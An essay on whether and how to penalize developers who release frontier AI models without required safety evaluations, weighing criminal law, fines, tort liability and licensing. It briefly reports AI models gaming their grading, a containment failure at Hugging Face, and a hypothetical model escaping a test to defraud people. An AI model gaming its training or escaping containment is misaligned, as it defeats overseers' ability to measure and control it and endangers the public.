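Supporters of the test disagree about whether wrongfulness is only a requirement for criminalizing conduct or also a reason to do so. In *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*, Duff separates two claims. Negative legal moralism holds that the state may not criminalize conduct unless it is wrong. On that claim alone, the case for a ban has to come from elsewhere, usually the harm it would prevent. Positive legal moralism holds that wrongness is itself a reason to criminalize conduct, although other reasons may outweigh it. Neither claim implies the other, and Duff accepts both.

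The American legal philosopher Michael Moore takes the positive claim furthest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks there is some reason to criminalize every kind of wrong, including breach of contract and treachery among friends. Considerations such as privacy and liberty then keep most of these wrongs out of the criminal code. Duff counts only public wrongs, which concern people as members of a political community, so on his view the betrayal of a friend gives the state no reason to act.

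For frontier AI, this dispute about scope hardly matters, because a release that endangers thousands of strangers is a public wrong on any account. It matters more whether wrongfulness is only a necessary condition for criminalizing conduct or also a reason to do so. If prosecuting reckless developers deterred nobody, someone who held only the negative view would lose the main argument for the offense. Moore would still see a reason to punish culpable developers, because they deserve it.

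Duff would also see a reason to prosecute, but he requires more than wrongness. The conduct must call for a response from the whole community instead of a lawsuit by its victims, and there must be good reason to focus that response on the wrong. A skipped evaluation calls for a collective response, since it may endanger the public and leaves no identifiable victim to sue. It is less certain that the response should focus on blame. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, learning how the containment had failed was arguably more urgent than condemning anyone for it.

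### A skipped test of a harmless model

Lawyers call conduct *malum in se* if it would be wrong without any law against it, and *malum prohibitum* if it is wrong only because the law prohibits it. Releasing a model in order to help terrorists is wrong in itself. Reporting a safety incident on the sixteenth day, when California allows fifteen, is wrong only because of the deadline. Skipping an evaluation falls partly into each category. People who build a product that might be lethal ought to check it before releasing it to the public, whatever the law says, but morality does not determine which tests they should run.

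Suppose a statute requires certain tests before a model is released, and a developer releases one without running them. A university laboratory later establishes that the model has no dangerous abilities, so the release endangered nobody. Did the developer do anything wrong?

Duff's argument implies that breaking a safety regulation is wrong if the regulation serves the common good and imposes a burden that citizens should accept. He holds that the criminal law should condemn only conduct that is already wrong, but that other branches of law can make conduct wrong. Tax evasion, for example, is impossible without a tax system. Once a fair system exists, evasion breaches a civic duty, and the state may then make that breach a crime.

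An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Duff explains part of this wrong as unfairness. A tax evader may cause no measurable harm, but she benefits from a system that others pay for. Similarly, a developer that skips an evaluation gains time on competitors that run it, while sharing in any public trust their testing earns. On this account, the developer wrongs other people as soon as it releases the model, and the laboratory's later finding does not change that.

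The strength of the argument depends on how well the required test protects people. If the statute required an obsolete evaluation that every model passed, skipping it would deprive nobody of protection. Duff suggests that citizens may have a duty to obey even a foolish rule out of respect for the democratic process that produced it, but he does not develop the point.

Husak is more doubtful. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Overcriminalization*, he regards wrongfulness as one of four limits internal to criminal law, meaning that the law is already committed to them. He argues that offenses that are wrong only because they are prohibited cannot satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficult cases, in which some people break a generally useful rule when doing so is safe, and a few are so skilled that they could break it routinely without creating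 more risk than everyone else. Unless someone can explain why these violations are wrong, the wrongfulness test would remove even traffic rules from the criminal law.

A developer that ran no tests is a poor example of the skilled violator, because it did not know that its model was safe. A better example is a developer that ignored the statute's list because its staff had designed a stricter evaluation, and ran that instead. It knew as much about its model as the law could have required. Husak's doubt is persuasive in this case, and a conviction would be hard to defend as an accurate statement about the developer's conduct.

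Duff's later book, *The Realm of Criminal Law* (2018), suggests a solution based on a provision of the Model Penal Code that tells courts to dismiss a prosecution if the conduct did not cause or threaten the harm the offense is meant to prevent. This would protect the developer with the stricter test, but it might also protect the developer that tested nothing and got lucky, since a harmless model threatened nobody. Legislators could avoid this by defining that harm in the statute as the release of models whose dangers nobody has checked. They would still be relying on prosecutors and judges to recognize a stricter test.

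The legal scholar Vincent Chiao thinks this search for a moral wrong is a mistake. He points out that most modern offenses are regulatory and that even theft depends on artificial rules about property, as Miller explains in *The End of the Criminal Law?*, a 2020 review of Chiao's book. Chiao justifies criminal law by what it does for public institutions, since people cooperate with shared rules more readily when they know that others cannot break them freely. In *Criminal Law as Public Law II*, a chapter of the book, he argues that a criminal law should be supported only if the institution whose rules it enforces is worth supporting and using criminal law in that context is consistent with the principles that make the institution worth supporting.

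On Chiao's view, the main issue would be whether a system of mandatory testing is worth having and needs criminal penalties to survive. A prosecutor would not have to show that the harmless release was immoral. One skipped test would not destroy the system, but if the state overlooked it, other developers would have less reason to keep paying for their own tests. Chiao's standard is still demanding, because he treats punishment as a last resort and wants the state to compare it with everything else that might work.

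Miller objects that criminal courts deliver moral verdicts whether or not theorists want them to. A conviction publicly labels someone a criminal, whether they killed a person or broke an administrative rule. If that label can't be justified, he argues, criminal law is only administrative law with heavier sanctions. Chiao's argument alone might therefore justify severe regulatory penalties for a skipped frontier AI evaluation, but it would not explain why the manager responsible deserves the stigma of a conviction.

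The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If breaking a valuable institution's rules helps destabilize it, people often have a moral duty to follow those rules. Chiao's reason for punishing the developer is then also a reason to think the developer acted wrongly.

If so, almost any breach of a sensible rule can count as wrong, including the late incident report. Lee (2022), in *Mala Prohibita, the Wrongfulness Constraint, and the Problem of Overcriminalization*, concludes that requiring crimes to be wrongful does little to stop legislatures from creating too many of them. He worries more that criminal laws can become oppressive even when they meet this requirement. Showing that a skipped evaluation is wrong is therefore not enough to justify a prison sentence. The wrong must be serious, and its seriousness depends largely on what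 the people responsible knew.

### One release, four states of mind

In a hypothetical case, a manager at a frontier developer approves the release of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and nobody has run the required evaluation. These facts stay the same while her state of mind varies across the Model Penal Code's four levels of culpability.

If she releases the model so that a group planning an attack can use it, she acts with purpose, and she would be guilty even without a special law about AI.

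Now suppose she wants nobody to be hurt, but her biosecurity team has shown her the model coaching volunteers through the critical steps, and she believes what she saw. She knows the model is dangerous, but she is not practically certain that anyone will die. So if an attack followed and prosecutors charged her with causing the deaths, they could probably prove only recklessness about those deaths.

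In a third version, the team emails her on Thursday to say that some early results are worrying and that the full evaluation would show in two weeks whether they are right to worry. A rival is launching on Monday. She reads the email, accepts that the team may be right and approves the release anyway. She is reckless if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable.

She is at most negligent if she never opened the email and it did not occur to her to ask about testing. If a subordinate showed her convincing forged results, she is not at fault, although she could still be convicted of a strict liability offense.

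Few people would hesitate to condemn the manager who acted with purpose or knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute over negligence. Some theorists think nobody should be a criminal for failing to notice a risk, while others reply that a person is to blame if the failure comes from arrogance or indifference. Most serious prosecutions of frontier developers would probably be for recklessness. Their managers are unlikely to want a catastrophe or feel sure of one, but many of them work among people who discuss catastrophes constantly.

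It is also the level most open to dispute, partly because definitions of it vary. The Model Penal Code's definition requires the risk to be substantial, while the encyclopedia's does not. That requirement rarely matters when someone fires a gun into a crowd, but it could decide a case about a 1 in 10,000 chance of 100,000 deaths.

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court allowed a reckless manslaughter charge against a skier who had struck and killed another man. It reasoned that an unlikely harm can still be a substantial risk if it is grave enough, and gave the example of firing a revolver with one loaded chamber at someone's head. That reasoning gives prosecutors in catastrophe cases only slight support. A court might accept it and still decide that a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is too small, since the revolver's one-in-six chance is nearly 1,700 times greater.

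A jury can more easily decide whether a risk was unjustifiable when the charge concerns a skipped test. The manager has to explain why it was worth releasing the model two weeks early without knowing how dangerous it was, but she doesn't have to show that its benefits outweigh its dangers. If she had run the test, found some danger, added safeguards and then released the model, the jury would have to judge the value of the whole product, which is much harder.

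Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a manager can escape liability by leaving a warning email unread. American courts partly close this gap by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the person believed that the fact she was avoiding was highly probable. Someone who avoids learning about a small chance of disaster does not meet that condition. Making it a crime to knowingly release a model without its required evaluation would avoid the problem, because prosecutors would only have to prove that the defendant knew that no one had run the evaluation.

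### What developers' own warnings prove

Leaders of frontier companies have publicly warned that AI could be catastrophic. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Such warnings have become more urgent. At the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading.

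General warnings of this kind do not prove that a manager was reckless about a particular release. A car executive who says that road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year has not admitted to knowing about a faulty brake. Christiano was describing a trend across the industry. His warning would count against the manager only if she had heard it, had taken it seriously and had reason to connect it with her model. Even then, he was warning about a different danger from a model helping someone with a biological weapon.

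The companies' published risk thresholds are more specific. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, for example, required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A company that writes such a threshold has identified a danger, decided that the danger would change how it should release a model, and usually said how it will check for it. Its managers would struggle to claim that they had never considered the danger. But a threshold doesn't show whether a given model has reached it.

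The best evidence concerns the release itself. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, and it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The company thus explicitly acknowledged a risk in a named model. Its statement is evidence of care because it applied the safeguards, but if it had written the same assessment and released the model without them, a prosecutor would have had strong evidence that it was aware of the risk.

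In one situation, a general warning can be stronger evidence of what the manager believed about a particular model. Suppose she has said that she expects the next generation of models to be able to help with weapons, and then releases a next-generation model without testing it. Because she didn't test it, she has no information that distinguishes it from the models she warned about, so her general belief applies to it too. A warning is stronger evidence when it is narrower and when the company has done less testing.

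Courts should still be careful with this evidence. Some executives may exaggerate the dangers of their products because a dangerous product sounds powerful, and if the law treated every public warning as proof of guilt, companies would learn to stop giving warnings.

### What the manager could say in her defense

The manager in the email case would probably offer racing pressure as her first excuse. She might say that if her company had waited two weeks, its rival would have released an equally dangerous model anyway, and the public would have been no safer.

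Criminal law gives competitive pressure little weight as an excuse. Duress under the Model Penal Code requires a threat of unlawful force, and losing customers does not qualify. The Code also allows a defense for people who choose the lesser of two evils, but a manager who skipped a safety test to keep up with a rival would have to show that skipping it prevented something worse. The rival's release of an untested model would not make hers safe either, because a second untested model gives an attacker another chance of finding one that helps.

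A better version of the defense is that a careful company must stay at the frontier so that careless ones do not dominate it. That may justify building the model, but it is a strange reason for skipping the test, because testing is much of what makes the company careful. OpenAI's safety framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. But OpenAI committed to first confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment, and checking that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A manager who quietly skipped an evaluation over a weekend could not claim to have followed such a policy.

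The race also bears on whether the conduct was wrong before there was a law. Duff discusses Tadros's example in which many people carry knives, so carrying one for protection is permissible. A criminal ban makes the streets safe enough that nobody needs a knife, and carrying one becomes wrong only then. Tadros offers this as a case of justified punishment for conduct that was innocent before the ban. Duff replies that a regulation would already make carrying a knife wrong in general, provided the law allowed a defense for people who still reasonably needed a knife.

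Developers who cut corners because their rivals do resemble the knife carriers, although a knife kept for self-defense endangers others much less than an untested model with expert knowledge of weapons. A law that requires every domestic competitor to test its models removes most of this excuse, but not all of it if an important rival is in a country without such a law. A legislature might reasonably allow for that when it sets the sentence. It should not make foreign competition a complete defense, because developers could nearly always point to some competitor abroad.

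The manager might instead say that she honestly thought the model was safe, and that many experts agreed. This is a stronger defense, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. If she considered the evidence and sincerely concluded that there was no real danger, she was not reckless, even if she was wrong.

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford described a case similar to the manager's. A shipowner doubts that his old ship is seaworthy, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford blamed the owner despite his sincerity, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had, and said he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The manager could have run the evaluation, just as the owner could have had the ship inspected.

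Clifford was writing about moral guilt, and a criminal court would have to be more cautious about convicting someone for a sincere belief. But knowing that other experts disagree is a kind of awareness of the risk. If qualified colleagues told the manager that the model might be dangerous, and a two-week test could show who was right, her confidence is a weak reason not to run the test. Good-faith disagreement is a much better defense when no available test could settle the question, as with many forecasts of an AI takeover.

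She might also argue that nobody has settled what a reasonable developer does. The Model Penal Code measures recklessness and negligence against the conduct of a law-abiding or reasonable person in the same situation. Courts know from long experience what to expect of drivers and doctors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and their methods change every few months.

In civil cases, following industry custom does not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed storm warnings and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Criminal courts have less room to judge precautions in hindsight, because defendants are entitled to fair warning. Duff thinks that when the danger of some conduct is not obvious, as was once true of drunk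 driving, the state should educate people about it before making the conduct a crime. Frontier developers need less education than most because they issued many of the warnings themselves, but a developer can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing which precautions are enough.

A statute can supply the missing standard by listing the tests a developer must run. The defense would then fail for a manager who skipped a listed test, but it would still work for one who ran them all and misjudged how strong the safeguards needed to be.

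## Could fines, licenses or damages do the job instead?

A manager who skips a test that a statute requires has few excuses, but the state may still not need to prosecute her. Under the last-resort test, the state should not use criminal law if a milder measure would protect the public equally well. German scholars have written the most about this principle, and its most authoritative statement is in a 1975 abortion decision by Germany's Constitutional Court.

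In *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)*, the Swedish scholar Nils Jareborg sketches the order in which a state should try its options. It should start by presuming that it need not interfere. If it must, it should try support, insurance and licensing before coercion. If it needs sanctions, private lawsuits may be preferable to administrative penalties, and both come before prison. He adds that criminal law may be unnecessary when the potential offenders are few and easy to identify, because officials can then supervise each of them. That describes frontier AI better than most dangerous activities, such as driving, because so few companies train frontier models that a government could put several inspectors in each.

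### What has to fail before prosecution?

Applying the test requires deciding what criminal law is for. Suppose its only purpose is prevention. A legislature should then imagine two countries that are identical except that one prosecutes developers for skipping evaluations and the other only fines them. Husak's *Applying Ultima Ratio* suggests this comparison for crimes in general. If fines alone deter skipping at least as well, prosecution is unjustified.

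Most theorists think criminal law exists to condemn wrongdoing as well as prevent it. Fines might prevent nearly every skipped test and still not give a reckless manager the condemnation they deserve. If milder measures must do both before they can replace criminal penalties, they will hardly ever qualify, because no other official procedure condemns people as forcefully as a conviction.

Husak thinks the test is weak even if prevention is the only goal, because the comparison leaves out the most likely policy, which is to use both kinds of measure. Rape, for example, is a crime, but victims can also sue and schools can teach that it is wrong. A country that combines criminal and civil measures will usually prevent more than a country that relies on either, so almost any crime that adds some deterrence would pass the test. Husak allows for exceptions such as drug possession, where a ban may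 attract teenagers to drugs and a criminal record can keep users from getting the jobs and housing that would have helped them quit.

Husak (2026), in *Should the criminal law be a last resort?*, reports that fewer theorists now endorse the last-resort principle, partly because critics have moved on to questioning whether the state should use criminal law at all. He would keep the principle but still expects little reform from it.

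The test is more useful if legislators compare a system of fines, damages and licensing with the same system plus a criminal offense, and require the offense to prevent enough additional harm to justify the prison terms and wrongful convictions that come with it. Jareborg considers it unrealistic to demand that a legislature try every alternative first. For frontier AI it would also be dangerous, since the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent might happen in the meantime. Legislators therefore have to reason from how each instrument works.

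### How large would a fine have to be?

Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a rule, and p is the chance that the state detects the breach and collects a fine. If the fine is F, the developer can expect to pay pF on average. A company that considers only money will break the rule whenever its gain is larger than that, so deterrence requires

pF ≥ G, which means F ≥ G/p

When the two sides are equal the company merely breaks even by cheating, so in practice the fine should be somewhat higher.

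In an illustrative case, skipping a safety evaluation saves a developer $2 billion, mostly by getting its model to market before a rival's. If one such breach in five leads to a fine, p is 0.2 and the fine must be at least

$2 billion / 0.2 = $10 billion

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, one ten-thousandth of that $10 billion. It would deter only breaches worth less than $1 million even if detection were certain, and only those worth less than $200,000 if the chance of detection were 20%. The European maximum, 3% of annual revenue, is much higher, but a company would need about $333 billion in revenue for the fine to reach $10 billion. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine would be at most $300 million, which at the same 20% chance of detection would cancel out a gain of about $60 million.

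This comparison somewhat understates what a company could lose under the American laws, because one episode may involve several violations and customers may leave a company that cheats. Still, California's attorney general would have to prove 10,000 violations to reach $10 billion in penalties. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed larger penalties. Its May 2024 version set the maximum at 10% of the cost of training the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) objected that training costs are easy to measure but may have little to do with how dangerous a model is.

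Economists usually base the fine on the harm instead of the gain. In *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* (2003), the law professor and economist Steven Shavell shows that if the fine equals the harm divided by the probability of being fined, people will break the rule only when they gain more than others lose. He also warns against fines that merely take away the gain. If an act brings someone $1,000 and costs others $1 million, and a court puts the gain at $950, the offender still comes out $50 ahead. If the fine is based on the $1 million harm, an error of that size still leaves it far above the gain.

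For a skipped AI evaluation, however, a fine based on harm can be too low. In the earlier example, a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. At $10 million a life, the expected cost is $100 million, so a test that would avert the disaster half the time is worth $50 million. Dividing by 0.2 gives a fine of $250 million. A company that stood to gain $2 billion could pay that and keep $1.75 billion. An economist might accept that result if the $2 billion were a benefit to society, but much of what a company earns by beating a rival to market is money the rival would otherwise have earned. A legislature that wants every developer to run the test has to base the fine on the gain and add a margin for error.

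It can also raise p, the chance of a penalty. If audits and whistleblowers raised p from 0.2 to 0.8, the required fine would fall from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. The smaller fine would also seem fairer, since people dislike a penalty that is large mainly because most offenders escape. In Shavell's littering example, few people would accept a $200 fine for an act that seems to deserve $10 or $20. A judge might feel the same about fining a company $10 billion for not testing a model that turned out to be harmless.

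### The deterrence trap

A fine cannot collect more than the company has, whatever amount the statute allows. John Coffee, a professor of corporate law, called this the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of detection is 8%, the fine has to be $12.5 million to deter the crime, which is more than the company can pay. Increasing the fine further achieves nothing, because a company that cannot pay $500,000 has no more to fear from a fine of $5 million. In general, a company is in the trap whenever its gain from the crime, divided by the chance of detection, exceeds its wealth.

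Coffee expected the trap to matter more for safety offenses than for price-fixing. A price-fixing conspiracy involves several companies and many employees, and it often leaves conspicuous price patterns. A safety breach can stay inside one company, where those responsible can tell themselves they made a reasonable judgment. A skipped AI evaluation closely fits that description.

Some frontier developers are more exposed to the trap than others. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024 and could pay a $10 billion fine out of that profit. A younger company that spends its revenue on computing might not have the cash. The stakes may also grow faster than the companies' wealth. If being first to build a far more capable system were worth $100 billion and the chance of detection were 10%, the fine would have to be $1 trillion to deter the company.

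Very large fines also hurt people who did nothing wrong, which Coffee calls overspill. Shareholders lose money, workers may lose their jobs, and judges who foresee this hesitate to impose such fines. He proposed an equity fine, which a company pays in newly issued shares. This dilutes existing shareholders' holdings, leaves cash in the business for wages, and lets the state take a share of what investors expect the company to earn.

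Equity fines would suit frontier developers, since investors often value them at many times their annual revenue. In October 2025, OpenAI's employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, so a $10 billion equity fine would have taken about 2% of it. Coffee (2021) accepts that this may seem harsh to shareholders, but argues that somebody has to feel the penalty and that large institutional investors can press managers to behave. An equity fine still cannot exceed the company's total value, so it makes the trap less common but does not remove it.

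Making a fine criminal does not help, because the company still cannot pay more than it has. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, thinks corporate criminal liability could be an important deterrent but largely fails today, partly because companies can avoid conviction through agreements and receive generous sentencing credits for compliance programs that did not work. Limited wealth matters less for individuals, because the state can threaten them with prison instead.

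### Paying for the damage

Unlike fines, damages normally depend on harm, and frontier developers can already owe them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, imposes a general duty to take reasonable care. A developer that breaches that duty and causes physical harm or property damage may have to pay.

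For a few activities, people are liable for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites a neighbor, however good the fence was. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, applies this strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. These are uncommon activities that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Weil argues that frontier AI development qualifies, since few companies do it and nobody knows how to make the models reliably safe.

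Courts might not agree. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, they rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and usually decline to apply strict liability to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its control. That could exclude much of the harm that people do with published model weights from strict liability.

Where it applies, strict liability requires officials to know less than a safety rule does, because they need not decide which test a developer should have run. The developer, which knows its model best, chooses the precautions and pays damages if they are not enough. Strict liability also removes an incentive to avoid investigating dangers. Under a negligence rule, a company's records of an investigation could later help a plaintiff prove that it was careless.

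But a company's wealth limits damages as well as fines. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the expected payout is only $5 million. A $10 million precaution that halves the risk would prevent $50 million in expected harm but save the developer only $2.5 million in expected damages, so a company that considered only its liability would not take it. Weil observes in Noema that once a company faces bankruptcy, further harm makes no difference to its finances.

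### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He calls these risks uninsurable and wants courts to charge for them in advance through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

The charge would come in near-miss cases, where a smaller accident reveals the larger danger. Suppose the model in the example also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a related accident that does $20 million in damage. To make the developer bear the $100 million expected cost of the disaster, a court would add punitive damages of

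$100 million / 0.01 = $10 billion

to the $20 million in compensation. The division by a probability is the same as in the formula for fines. Developers should then expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, which is the stated goal in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The break-in at Hugging Face would be a natural candidate, because OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage and similar failures of containment might have had much worse results.

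Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. This would raise the amount victims could collect and give insurers a say in risky releases, since a developer could not deploy a model that no one would insure. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, he combined insurance and punitive damages with strict liability. However, insurers normally cap what they will pay, and van der Merwe and colleagues suspect that catastrophic AI risks may be uninsurable.

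To set punitive damages, a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and experts can disagree about that chance by a factor of a thousand. The award in the example is also 500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional.

The scheme also depends on a smaller accident happening first. Weil acknowledges in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce such an accident. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a disaster much less likely. He replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts should give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are correlated. A developer would then pay most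 for accidents whose prevention would also have made the disaster less likely.

### A model bill, and the case against tort

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model state bill called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, so courts would not have to decide whether it is. A developer would be strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage would count toward these thresholds cumulatively over twelve months.

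The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes making frontier developers liable for catastrophes without requiring victims to prove negligence. It argues that victims could not prove negligence because only the companies have access to the evidence. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that merely use or build on a model would be exempt, and contracts that shifted the cost onto them would be void.

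The bill has no insurance requirement and no formula for punitive damages, and it applies only to catastrophes. It would therefore work best for disasters of intermediate size. At $10 million a life, a thousand deaths would cost $10 billion, which some developers could pay, but almost none could pay for a hundred thousand deaths. An accident that killed 50 people would usually fall outside the bill, and the victims' families would have to rely on existing law. The state attorney general could also seek civil penalties, but only up to $5 million per violation unless the harm involved critical infrastructure.

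The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes relying on tort law to govern frontier development. He mainly objects to holding developers liable for what their customers do. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used, and Ball thinks AI will become a similar platform. He imagines a spring whose water gives apes human intelligence. If the person selling the water were liable for everything anyone later did with that intelligence, the business would soon fail.

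Ball has practical objections too. Tort law encourages victims to sue whoever has the most money. He gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed. Judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them. One bad ruling could set back American companies in their competition with China. Victims would also receive only about half of the money awarded, and most of the rest would go to lawyers and administration. Under the federal compensation program for vaccine injuries, victims receive about 85%.

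The comparison with a phone company is weakest for the most dangerous misuse, because a frontier model, unlike a phone line, may itself supply the expertise that an attacker lacks. Ball's objection also does not cover accidents like those of July 2026. He accepts that a developer should probably face liability if a model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people. As an alternative for misuse, he proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer for stricter oversight, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do.

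Supporters of liability disagree about how much it can achieve. If forced to choose, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably prefer administrative regulation and use tort law to fill the gaps. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

### When nobody is left to sue

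If a model killed everyone, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay damages. A smaller disaster could have nearly the same effect if it destroyed the courts or the evidence of who was responsible. The company's managers would expect to die too, so they have a reason to be careful apart from the law. But if they think the chance of extinction is one in a billion, that reason is weak, and the threat of damages or prison afterward can't strengthen it.

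For harms of this kind, the law has to penalize earlier conduct, such as skipping a test or leaving a sandbox unsealed. Shavell's analysis shows that this also allows smaller penalties. If an act has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 in harm, a penalty for the act need only be $100, while a penalty that depends on harm must be $1,000. The threat can therefore deter a company with much less money. But officials have to estimate how likely the harm was, which they can avoid by waiting for it to happen.

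### Permission in advance

Licensing goes further, because a developer needs the state's permission before it acts. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told US senators that he favored creating an agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed AI laws without creating such a system.

Medicines show how a licensing system works. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration with the results of its trials. The agency reviews the evidence and can inspect the factories. If it approves the drug, it may attach conditions, such as warnings on the label or further studies. It can later withdraw approval if the drug proves unsafe.

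A frontier developer could follow similar steps. Its application would describe the model's capabilities, the evaluations it had run and its protections against theft. Reviewers would check the results, repeat some of the tests and try to defeat the safeguards. They might approve the model on condition that the developer release it in stages, report incidents and repeat the evaluations after major updates. If the developer broke those conditions, or if a new danger emerged, the authority could suspend or revoke the license and order the developer to withdraw the model.

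Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer. A state that wants to fine a developer has to prove a breach, but a license applicant has to show that its model is safe enough, so the model stays off the market if the evidence is unclear. Revocation also avoids part of the deterrence trap. A company that loses its license loses the future income from the model, so the penalty grows with the model's value, even if the company has little cash.

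But licensing also delays careful developers as well as careless ones, whereas a criminal prohibition leaves careful developers free to act, even though Jareborg counts licensing among the milder measures. A licensing authority also needs staff who understand the models. Ball doubts that Congress would fund such an agency properly, and points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces controls on AI chip exports with too little money and outdated computers. He adds that developers change their models almost weekly, so approval of a particular version would soon be out of date. He would rather regulate companies than models. A licensing authority could do this by approving a developer's safety system as a whole and reviewing only major new models separately.

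None of this restrains a company that never applies for a license. A regulator cannot revoke a license the company doesn't have, and a fine for acting without one again has to satisfy F ≥ G/p to deter. Established licensing systems therefore rely on criminal offenses. Shipping an unapproved new drug across US state lines can lead to a year in prison, or three years if the seller meant to defraud or mislead. Willfully operating a nuclear reactor without a license can lead to ten years. In the United Kingdom, running a regulated financial business without authorization can lead to up to two years, but people who took all reasonable precautions have a defense.

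Prosecution can therefore support licensing as well as substitute for it. As with a skipped test, the prosecutor would have to prove only that the company knowingly trained or released the model without the required license, not that the model was dangerous.

### From a warning letter to prison

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the sociologist John Braithwaite, describes how an agency can combine these sanctions. Their enforcement pyramid rises from persuasion at the base through warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and license suspension to license revocation at the tip. Officials normally start at the base, move up if the company resists and move down again if it cooperates. Most cases should end near the base because companies know that harsher sanctions can follow. An agency whose only sanction is drastic is in a weaker position because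 companies expect it to hesitate to use it.

License revocation ranks above criminal penalties in this pyramid because it can put a company out of business, while a criminal fine usually does not. The order fits companies better than individuals, since most managers would rather see their employer lose its license than go to prison themselves. California's frontier AI law requires no license and creates no specific crime, so its pyramid stops at civil penalties.

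Gradual escalation also assumes that officials can act again if a mild response fails. They may not have that chance if they answer the release of an untested and dangerous model with a warning letter. Braithwaite has treated starting with the mildest response as a presumption, which leaves room for an immediate stop order when the danger is grave.

The state should use fines as fully as it can before adding prison. A fine moves money from the offender to the state, so society loses little beyond the cost of collecting it. Prison costs the state money and takes away the prisoner's liberty and work, and nobody receives what the prisoner loses. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, supports adding prison where the fine needed to deter someone exceeds their assets. This is most likely when the person has little money, stands to gain a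 lot and will probably escape punishment.

Even rich people can be unable to pay a large enough fine. Suppose a manager has $20 million and expects an early launch to add $10 million to the value of her shares. If the chance of a penalty is 20%, a personal fine would have to be $50 million to offset that gain, which is more than she can pay. A fine on the company may not deter her either, because she might have sold her shares and left before the company pays it. The company could perhaps reimburse her for a personal fine, but she would have to serve a prison sentence herself.

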